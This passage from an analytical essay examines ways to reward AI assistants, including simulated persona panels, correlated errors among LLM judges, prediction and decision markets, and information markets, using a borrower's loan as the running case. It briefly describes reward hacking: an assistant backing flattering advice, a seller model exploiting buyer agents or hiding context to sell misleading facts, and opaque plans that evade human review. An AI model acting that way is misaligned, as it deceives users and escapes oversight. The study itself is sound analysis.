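A narrow spread matters most under aggregation rules that protect the worst-off. In the loan example, the borrower, his wife and his sister scored answer A, under which the sister guarantees the loan, at 7, 7 and 1. In Peng's studies, the typical spread among twins was 63 per cent of the human spread. If each score's distance from the panel's average shrank to 63 per cent, the sister's 1 would become about 2.5. The mean would still be 5, so a designer who averaged the scores would see no difference. Under the minimum rule, A's deficit against answer C, which all three score at 5, would fall from 4 points to about 2.5, and training would push the policy away from A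 less strongly than the sister's real position warrants.

More detailed information about each person reduces these distortions but doesn't remove them. In Park's later version, the simulated spread was 70 per cent of the human figure with demographics alone and 87 per cent with interviews and surveys. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on interviews and surveys.

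Fine-tuning on human answers can widen the spread of a model's answers while making its predictions of individuals worse. In the case Ahn and colleagues examined, it raised the typical spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the model then captured less than half as much of what was distinctive about each person's answers and became worse at predicting the average answer. Park's fine-tuned model improved on both accuracy and spread, but it had trained on responses from the same study. A panel that scores new replies lacks that advantage, and its designer can't treat variety among its members as evidence that they resemble real people.

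### Whom the simulations get wrong

Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from moderate. These groups may include many of the people a designer would most want on a panel about borrowing. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that such differences in accuracy can leave some people's preferences poorly represented in training.

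Interviews and surveys narrowed most of these gaps in Park's study. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, which is no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. All the participants were Americans interviewed in English, so the study can't show whether interviews would also fix the poor results on the World Values Survey.

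Simulated people also tend to know too much. On questions with correct answers, including some about fees and surcharges, Peng's twins often showed perfect knowledge when their human counterparts did not. They also reasoned more like textbook rational agents. Of the eight distortions in Park's comparison, this was the only one that richer information did not reduce. A simulated borrower might therefore see the true cost of a 24 per cent loan when the real one would miss it. The simulated borrower could then judge the advice better but predict the real borrower's rating of it less accurately.

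### Sharing the raters' tastes

A panel that imitates people accurately also copies their faults. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models and various prompts, and had them choose between pairs of replies. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three human raters 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another human did (66 per cent). But people preferred the longer reply in 62 per cent of cases, and the simulated raters did so in 64 per cent. People also preferred replies containing lists 69 per cent of the time, and the simulated raters favoured lists too. Both kinds of rater may therefore prefer a longer answer with more bullet points even when it doesn't help the person who asked.

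Designers can also have judges score separate qualities and learn from data how much each should count. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten language-model judges, each scoring replies on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They trained a small network to predict from the ten scores how a persona would rate the reply. The 14 personas included a child, a professor and a chief executive.

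On 2,000 examples, the learned combination explained 58 per cent of the variation in the personas' ratings, compared with 50 per cent for the plain average of the judges and 35 per cent for the best single judge. Rescaling the scores with a linear formula explained 54 per cent, so much of the gain came from calibration. The system explained more of the variation, about 69 per cent, when it predicted the average of all 14 personas instead of one drawn at random. It predicted the student's ratings much better than the child's. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions, which should worry a designer interested in welfare.

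This experiment used no human ratings. A language model played the personas and supplied the "true" preferences, so the study shows only that simulated judges can predict simulated people. If both share a mistaken view of what a child or a chief executive wants, that mistake will raise the score. Sprejer and colleagues' result does suggest that several judges can be better than one when each measures something different, but it doesn't extend to judges who all answer the same question.

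### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

The usual argument for adding judges is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has two possible answers, each judge is more likely than not to be right, and the judges err independently, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier loan payment example, going from three judges to nine raises the majority's reliability from about 90 to about 98 per cent.

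The theorem depends on independence, and a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish measures how much is lost without it. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes have no bearing on the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same items. If k judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², the variance of their average error is

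σ² (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so

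n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little. A hundred would have an effective number of independent judges (n_eff) of only 2.5, and as the number of judges k grows, n_eff approaches a limit of 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns at each level of difficulty, but made their errors independent. The simulated majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

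Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence problems, where the shortfalls were 14.0 and 7.6 points. The panel scored 72.0 per cent against the best single judge's 71.8 on one set, 77.7 against 84.2 on another, and 88.7 against 91.2 on the third. The panel therefore did not produce the gain that the jury theorem seems to imply. It may still be a reasonable choice when there are no correct labels, because a developer would need them to know which judge was best.

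People did better on this measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels contained between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favors people, because a mistake that most of them made would count as the correct answer. The estimate also draws labels at random from each item's pool, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that language models share more of their mistakes than people do.

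Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. It raised the score on the first dataset from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, even though the weights used correct labels that a developer would usually lack. The best stable result on any dataset closed about 11 per cent of the gap. Weighting cannot help when all nine judges are wrong, because there is no correct vote to favour. One method inferred each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, which can reward shared mistakes. On the first dataset, it did worse than a simple majority. Another method used the correlations between judges. It closed 21 per cent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the simple majority on another.

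Using judges from more companies also does little to reduce correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge.

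Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why lower correlation can bring so little benefit. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + φ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose two judges each err on 20 per cent of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors (φ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the less correlated judge is also slightly less accurate and errs 24 per cent of the time, the rate is 9.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations, and saw the same fall in correlation when they paired models from different families. Shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and they rose slightly with a second way of reading the verdicts.

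All this evidence comes from tasks with an accepted answer. Kohli's main tests concern language inference. In a further test, the judges chose the better of two replies, and the panel had 1.99 effective votes. None of these tests measures welfare, and advice about a loan may have no accepted answer to compare the judges with. The same panel could have a different φ on such advice.

A panel of personas faces a similar problem, because one model usually plays all the members. Peng's twins answered more like the same model with no persona than like the people they represented. They therefore probably shared many of the model's leanings, which adding more twins would not average out. Peng and colleagues calculated that the average answer of ten randomly chosen people would be about as far from the true human average as the twins' average was.

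## How does a prediction market produce a reward?

Simulated judges lose nothing by being wrong, so when a whole panel shares a mistake, no member has a reason to look for it. In a prediction market, anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. The payments follow a scoring rule, which is easiest to understand with a single forecaster.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose a developer asks a debt counsellor how likely a borrower is to make all his payments this year, and she privately puts the chance at 0.8. The developer counts the outcome as 1 if he makes them all and 0 if he doesn't. Fining her according to the distance between her forecast and the outcome would encourage her to exaggerate. If she forecasts 0.8, she expects a fine of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, but if she forecasts 1, she expects a fine of 0.20.

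Squaring the distance removes the temptation. If she believes the chance is q and reports p, her expected fine is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, which depends only on her belief, but she can make the first term zero by reporting p = q. Her expected fine is then 0.16, against 0.20 for a forecast of 1 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Forecasters call this fine the Brier score. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if reporting one's true belief earns a higher expected score than any other report. Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

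These rules make honesty the best strategy only for someone who cares about nothing but the expected payment. A counsellor who earns a commission on the loan has another reason to call it safe.

### A market that always quotes a price

A developer with several forecasters could score each one separately and average their answers. The economist Robin Hanson proposed instead that they take turns revising a single public forecast. Each forecaster is paid the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing, and making it worse loses money. Because each forecaster in effect pays the previous one's score, the developer pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last.

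With the logarithmic rule, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) sets out, a trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives

b × ln(p′ / p)

The sponsor chooses b, the market's liquidity, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and the market's probability that the borrower makes all his payments is 0.5. A trader raises it to 0.6. If he makes them all, she earns 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or $18.20. If he misses one, she loses 100 × ln(0.5/0.4), or $22.30, because her trade lowered the probability of that outcome from 0.5 to 0.4. If she believes the chance he makes them all is 0.6, her expected gain is 0.6 × 18.2 − 0.4 × 22.3, or about $2.00. Raising the probability to 0.7 would instead give her an expected loss of about 20 cents, so she stops at 0.6.

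This looks like an ordinary purchase to the trader. A program called a market maker sells her about 40.5 contracts, each paying $1 if the borrower makes all his payments, and raises the price from 50 to 60 cents as she buys. She pays $22.30 in total and gets back either $40.50 or nothing. The program will always trade, so she doesn't have to find a person who disagrees with her. People may be reluctant to accept a bet because they suspect that the other side knows more. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) explains that Hanson's design has a patron subsidise the market maker to overcome this reluctance.

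In a market with N possible outcomes that starts with equal odds, the subsidy can cost the sponsor at most b × ln N, which is $69 here. A larger b gives people more to gain from sharing what they know, but also raises the sponsor's maximum loss.

The guarantee of honesty is weaker in a market than for a single forecaster. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states the guarantee for a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues point out that someone who can trade again may gain by misleading other traders and then correcting the resulting error.

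### From a price to a reward

To turn a price into a reward, the developer needs contracts on an outcome that matters to the user. Suppose the borrower will rate, a year from now, how the assistant's advice worked out for him. A contract pays 10 cents per point, so a rating of 7 out of 10 pays 70 cents. Traders read his question and the assistant's reply, then buy and sell. If contracts on the small-loan answer trade at 70 cents and contracts on the reassuring answer at 45, the developer can use 0.70 and 0.45 as the rewards and train the assistant without waiting a year for the ratings. The price takes the place of the reward model's score in RLHF. A developer who can't afford a market for every reply could train a reward model on the prices of those that have one.

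In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers lowered their ratings of the harmful assistant once they knew what they had bought. A trader who predicted this drop could have profited by selling until the price fell to the later rating.

The idea goes back to futarchy, a form of government Hanson proposed. In Hanson's (2013) *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact, and speculators bet on which proposals will increase it. According to Hanson's *Futarchy* page, traders estimate national welfare twice, once assuming the government adopts a proposal and once assuming it does not. The market cancels and refunds the bets whose condition is not met. The government adopts the proposal if traders expect higher welfare with it than without it.

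In a market that rewards an AI, traders likewise supply beliefs about consequences, while whoever writes the contract supplies the values. A contract on the borrower's own rating doesn't measure how his sister fares, however good the traders are. The developer could write one on the average of his rating and hers, but that requires choosing an aggregation rule, just as with a panel. The developer could also base the reward on the assistant's own trading profits, but that would reward it for information rather than for good outcomes.

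### What do the contracts settle on?

Traders have a reason to be accurate only if they expect the contract to pay out based on something other than their own opinions. No record shows how well the borrower's life is going, so the contracts must settle on something else, and the proposed designs differ mainly in what that is.

One is delayed human approval. People would judge the consequences of a decision soon after it, a year later, ten years later and even a century later, with no final date. This is meant to keep deception from ever becoming safe, since a trader who backed flattering advice could still lose money when people came to regret it. But distant payments give traders little incentive now. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the play-money prediction site Manifold, points out that a trader can always put the money in a savings account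 instead. At 4 per cent interest, someone certain of receiving $1 in ten years should pay no more than 68 cents for it today, and for $1 in a century no more than 2 cents. Delayed approval also still depends on what people know. If the borrower never learns that he could have had a cheaper loan, he may rate his advice highly for life, and traders who predict this correctly will profit.

Another design has real judges settle a random share of the questions. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this for bets on whether published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. Repeating every experiment would cost too much, so each might have a 5 per cent chance of being repeated. Contracts on the repeated experiments pay 20 times the usual amount and the rest pay nothing, so a trader's expected payoff is the same as if researchers repeated them all.

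For the assistant, judges could investigate one loan in 20 a year after the advice, by interviewing the borrower and his sister and looking at their accounts. InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts would then require about 1,550 investigations. Traders would stay honest because they couldn't tell which cases the judges would examine. But the trade that earned $18 or lost $22 would now earn $365 or lose $446 in the few cases that were investigated, and many people would choose not to trade. The sponsor can reduce this problem by promising that exactly one of every 20 markets will settle, so that traders can stake the same money in all 20. The price is still only a forecast of what the judges would decide, so traders will overlook the sister if the judges do.

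This design has worked with real traders. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random from the rest. In the highest-priced group, 83 per cent of studies replicated, compared with 33 per cent in the lowest-priced group. This shows that prices can be informative even when most of the studies in the random draw are never repeated. The conditions were favourable, though, because a statistical test decided each case, and choosing a study for replication did not affect whether its finding was true.

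A market can also settle on its own later forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the forecast closer to it. If someone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and the last forecast is 0.7, the logarithmic rule with b = 100 pays

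100 × [0.7 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.5)] ≈ 6.1

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because someone who forecasts just before the close could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier forecasters have less power to do this, since many others add their own information before the close. The last forecaster knows more than anyone before, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. If everybody repeats the starting forecast, nobody earns anything because nobody has improved on it.

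Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest if the others are. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent of the others' once the truth is known. Language models would probably violate the last assumption, because they share many mistakes, as Kohli's judges did. If the last forecaster shares an error with the earlier ones, the market will reward the earlier ones for that error.

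*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that an ordinary market settling on its own price is a bubble with no underlying value, so there is little reason to expect accuracy. It also describes a replication market whose organisers paid out on final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but they had believed that real results would settle their bets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* recounts how the carmaker Ford changed its internal markets midway so that traders were guessing at one another's opinions, and the prices lost their predictive value.

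The most extreme version is a market in shares of utility that never pay out. Traders would value these shares, like collectors' items, by what others will pay for them. The prices would still have to be consistent with one another. For example, a share might be worth 60 cents if the borrower takes the loan and 40 cents if he refuses. If the two are equally likely, the share should cost 50 cents now, and a trader could profit from any other price. Trading therefore keeps the prices consistent, but nothing ties them to how the borrower's life actually goes, so prices implying that everyone is happier in debt could be just as consistent as accurate ones.

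### Why conditional prices can mislead

A developer who wants to compare several replies needs a price for each, but the borrower receives only one, so the market has to refund bets on the others, as in futarchy. The price of a reply is therefore a forecast of how things will go in the cases where the assistant sends it, which may be quite different from the effect of sending it.

Suppose the assistant can recommend action A or action B, and a score out of 100 measures the borrower's position a year later. A yields 75 in good times and 15 in bad. B yields 80 in good times and 20 in bad, so B is always 5 points better. But suppose the assistant recommends A only in good times and B only in bad. Traders who know this will price A at 75 and B at 20. Both prices are accurate forecasts, yet a developer who used them as rewards would train the assistant to recommend A, the worse action.

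*Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection to futarchy in 2015. The blogger Dynomight made it again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* with a thought experiment about two coins. A Manifold user then turned the experiment into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which kind coin B is.

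Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders drove coin B's price to about 90 per cent. This was rational because they could lose almost nothing by overpaying. If coin B turned out to be the tails kind, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip coin A instead, and the traders would get their money back.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price was badly biased, but attributes this to new information arriving after traders set the price and before someone made the decision. He proposes announcing in advance when the decision will be made and letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade before then. His post *Decision Selection Bias* argues that serious distortions are rare, and that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't reflect. For the assistant, this means showing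 traders everything it knows about the borrower.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this isn't enough, even if the market makes the decision itself. Its example is a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square, a wasteful monument to prosperity. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong, they will expect welfare to be high if it is approved. They will therefore pay more for contracts conditional on approval, the market will approve the bull, and their belief will have come true. The effect is largest when each trader knows only a little about the state of the economy, which is when a market should be most useful. The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence that this happens in practice. The main evidence is that Ford's traders were too optimistic about car features that the company might test.

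Refunds also give traders a reason to lie. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecast is currently two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, the worse investment, and pay her for correcting the solar forecast.

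### What randomising costs

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can remove this incentive to lie only by giving every action some chance of being chosen, even those that look bad. The market must also divide the payoffs for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it, so that forecasts about unlikely actions are worth as much on average as forecasts about likely ones.

The same remedy corrects the misleading prices for actions A and B. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, the assistant chooses by coin flip in 5 per cent of cases, and only those cases settle. Among them, each action is taken equally often in good and bad times, so A's price is 45 and B's is 50. The harm from bad advice seems small. Half of the random cases get A, which is 5 points worse, so the average loss across all borrowers is about an eighth of a point.

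Randomising would hardly help if every case still settled in the ordinary way. A's price would be 73.5 and B's 21.5, because the assistant would still recommend A mostly in good times.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe the drawbacks of randomising. The decision-maker must sometimes take an action that traders expect to be worse, and the less often this happens, the more the payoffs must be multiplied. At a probability of 5 per cent, the most that the sponsor can lose on the $69 market rises to almost $1,400. Some actions are also too harmful to try even once. For example, a developer can't tell a randomly chosen borrower to stop paying his mortgage just to give traders a reason to bet honestly.

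This remedy may suit training better than government, since a developer often has the policy write several replies to the same prompt anyway. With four replies, the developer could send one at random and pay four times the usual amount on that reply's contracts. The choice wouldn't depend on anything about the borrower, so the prices would reflect what each reply causes. But three-quarters of the borrowers would receive a reply other than the best of the four while making real decisions about their debts.

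### Too few traders, and some with other motives

Hanson's slides for *Conditional Markets* list thin markets and incentives to bias the price as problems. A market about one man's loan would be very thin. Asterisk (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the trading on Kalshi, a large real-money prediction market, is on sports. Kalshi's weekly questions about COVID-19 attracted an average of $8,000 each. One market gave a 3 per cent chance to a rise in German cases a week before the Omicron variant caused it. A single surprise is weak evidence of inaccuracy, and the article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts. The article's more useful comparison of thousands of markets found that higher trading volume went with greater accuracy in those lasting at least 90 days, but found no reliable relationship in shorter ones.

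A sponsor can pay for liquidity, but this quickly becomes expensive. One market with b = 100 for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts could cost up to $2.1 million, or $69 a prompt, whereas Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more. Setting b to 1 would cut the maximum to 69 cents a prompt. But the trader who expected to gain $2.00 by correcting the price would then expect to gain 2 cents, which is too little for a person to bother reading the conversation.

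The traders in a prediction market could be AI models. Luo and colleagues had language models bet on their own forecasts, with larger bets counting for more in the combined answer. This did about as well as methods that set the weights centrally. A market of AI traders would be cheap enough to use in training. It would also resemble a simulated panel whose members have money at stake, and if all the traders shared an error, none of them would bet against it.

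Manipulators normally lose money to better-informed traders, which deters them unless the decision is worth more to them than the loss. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of two firms competing for a government contract, where only 1 per cent of the bets settle, at random, and officials otherwise choose the firm with the higher price 80 per cent of the time. The worse firm could risk up to about 160 times the contract's value to prop up its own price and still expect to profit, because its bets would almost always be refunded. This calculation leaves out the multiplied payoffs that *Replication Markets* uses, which would restore the expected cost of manipulation if the manipulator could pay its losses.

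A lender could similarly profit from inflating the market price of advice to borrow. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways for the person behind a proposal to raise its price without improving it, and concludes that a robust system still needs human reviewers.

A price may also reward plans that no human understands. Suppose the assistant gives the borrower a strange sequence of instructions involving three banks and his sister's pension. Traders who have seen its strange plans succeed before may expect a high final rating and bid the price up, without knowing why this plan would work or whether it would work in a way the borrower would reject. A human rater who has to approve the plan in advance can refuse it if it makes no sense, and a developer who replaces the rater with a price loses that protection.

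### Forecasters trained on outcomes and prices

Researchers have trained language models with scoring rules, but for forecasting. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another real-money market. For each question, the model read headlines published before a cut-off date and gave a probability p. Its reward was −(p − y)², where y was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The largest run added about 100,000 machine-written questions.

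The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later questions, averaging seven forecasts for each. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happen. Lower is better in both columns. Always answering 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
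| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model was less accurate than the market, but its forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect. In a simulation, one small bet on every question cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52. Almost all the profit came from questions where the market probability was between 40 and 60 per cent.

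Turtel and colleagues also found that the training algorithm can undo the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule creates. One common algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which shrinks the rare, heavy penalties for confident mistakes. A model trained that way made 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Without the division, the figure was 7.9 per cent. A developer who used market payoffs as rewards would have to watch for the same effect.

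Market prices can also replace outcomes in this kind of training. A single outcome is a noisy signal, because an event with a 70 per cent chance still fails to happen three times in ten. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using market prices as a reward alongside outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available approximation to the true probabilities when it does not use outcomes.

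All these rewards are for accuracy. A forecaster who gives the borrower a 95 per cent chance of default earns an almost perfect score if the borrower defaults, and has no reason to prefer that he keep his car. An assistant rewarded with the price of a contract on the borrower's later well-being would earn little in the same case. Trained forecasters could trade in the market that rewards the assistant, but success at forecasting doesn't show that the assistant would learn to give good advice.

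A limited search of research preprints found no policy trained on live prices tied to people's welfare. The nearest experiments use small artificial agents. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), agents learned from the payoffs of a decision market. Wang and Pfeiffer later simulated a decision-maker choosing between two actions, advised by a group of agents. Each agent had a clue about one of the actions, which was right two times in three. The agents earned money by forecasting a similar clue that the decision-maker held privately, rather than the result of the action. Their pay therefore didn't depend on which action the decision-maker chose, so the choice didn't need to be randomised. After training, the group chose about as well as a calculation that used everyone's clues. Each action either succeeded or failed, and the decision-maker's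 clue was reliable by design. A developer who wanted to reward loan advice this way would first need a trustworthy clue about how the borrower's life will go.

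## Can a market reward an AI for useful information?

A prediction market needs an outcome to settle on, but nobody will run a contract on most of what the borrower needs to know, such as which of three lenders has the fairest terms or what his sister would owe if he stopped paying. In an information market, he would buy the answers directly, and a developer could use an assistant's earnings from selling them as its reward.

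Information is hard to sell, though, because a buyer can't try it and then give it back, as he could with a car. The borrower can't judge a report on lenders without reading it, and once he has read it he has no reason to pay. If he has to pay first, he must guess at the report's quality, so he won't pay the full price of a good one. Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which economists now call the buyer's inspection paradox.

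### A buyer that can forget

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, propose having a language model read the whole report and decide whether it is worth the price. The model keeps no memory of the report unless it buys it, so the seller can show everything without giving it away.

The Information Bazaar is a simulated marketplace built on this principle. The buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with priced offers, each containing the full text of a passage. Software narrows the offers to the three most relevant, and the buyer's agent reads those and chooses which to buy. The system then erases the passages it didn't buy from the agent's memory. The agent can use its purchases to think of follow-up questions and shop again, and then it writes an answer using only what it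 has bought.

The sellers stocked 725 research papers about language models. Each of the 110 questions came from a particular passage, the "gold passage", so the researchers knew what a good buyer would choose. In one test, an agent could buy the gold passage, two other relevant passages, or any combination. When GPT-4 could read the passages instead of only the titles, it bought the gold passage alone 17 per cent more often. The increase was 5 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent for Llama 2, largely because Llama 2 stopped buying other passages along with the right one. Agents that could read the passages before buying also gave better answers for the same money. When they couldn't, their answers stopped improving once they had spent about $50.

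Rahaman and colleagues also offer a proof that inspection never lowers the buyer's expected utility. The proof assumes that reading a passage can't make it less desirable, but their own agents turned down the alternatives more often after reading them, so the experiments are better support than the proof.

The experiment also showed that the models sometimes made poor purchases. GPT-3.5 tended to buy both of two rewordings of the same passage when they were offered at the same price, unless the prompt had it write an argument between a thorough character and a thrifty one. Llama 2 avoided the gold passage when it was cheap. All three models' choices depended partly on the order of the options. These models are old, and newer ones may make better choices. But the sellers in this experiment had fixed prices and learned nothing from their sales. A seller in training would get more reward for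 exploiting any weakness that remained in the buyers.

Forgetting doesn't stop every leak either. Suppose a seller offers a report on whether a lender charges hidden fees. An agent is more likely to buy a report that reveals fees than one that finds none, so if the agent returns without the report, the borrower learns for free that the lender is probably honest.

### Sales as a training reward

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a computer scientist at the University of Warwick, has proposed training models on such sales and calls the method reinforcement learning from market feedback. The human rater is a buyer with a problem to solve and money to spend. The model in training is the seller, which reads the problem and offers some information at a price. A language model inspects the offer on the rater's behalf and decides whether to buy, and the seller's profit is its reward. The seller also pays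 for the buyer's attention, which discourages worthless offers.

Suppose the assistant pays 50 cents to show the borrower's agent a $20 comparison of three lenders. If the agent buys it, the assistant's reward is 19.5. If not, the reward is −0.5. This seems to have two advantages over RLHF: rewards have a natural zero, because an assistant that offers nothing earns nothing, and a careless rater loses money.

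However, the reward is a price, which can be far from what the information is worth. If the comparison saves the borrower $700, the assistant earns only $19.50, and it would earn less if a rival sold the same facts for $5. The borrower might also pay well for advice on how to talk his sister into signing, and her possible losses wouldn't reduce the price. Pallavi Sudhir has published a sketch of a program for this market, but no results from training a model in it.

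*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests another way for buyers to set rewards. It describes systems in which many simple programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous holder, acts, and collects any reward that follows. One variant replaces the fixed reward function with "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want. Suppose one program collects loan offers and sells the right to act to a second program for $12. The second turns the offers into advice, for which the borrower has bid $20. It keeps $8 after paying the first program, so the borrower's single bid rewards both steps.

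The sister could bid too, though a bidder with little money would presumably have little influence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think consumers may be a useful way to represent people who want different things, but they raise the idea only briefly and have not tested it. They also acknowledge that trying out large numbers of programs is less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks.

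### True information that misleads

A buyer who inspects an offer can see what it contains but not what it leaves out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a forecast, and their numbers can be applied to the borrower's old car. He wants to know how likely it is to break down within a year of being repaired, and his initial estimate is 0.1. A seller has a survey showing that cars of this model often break down, which would raise the borrower's estimate to 0.4. The seller also knows that the survey covered mostly taxis, which would lower the estimate to 0.2.

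Suppose the borrower values a forecast by its logarithmic score. If the car does break down, the survey alone will have improved his score by ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, and the survey with its context by ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. The paper makes its comparison for this case. But the borrower has to pay before he knows what will happen, so he should pay according to the improvement he expects:

survey alone: 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.311

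survey with context: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044

The seller can charge seven times as much by keeping quiet about the taxis. Yet the survey alone makes the borrower worse off. Someone who knew about the taxis would calculate its value to him as

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.047

He would have done better to stay at 0.1. The Information Bazaar can't prevent this if the buyer's agent sees only the survey.

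### Shopping for information about information

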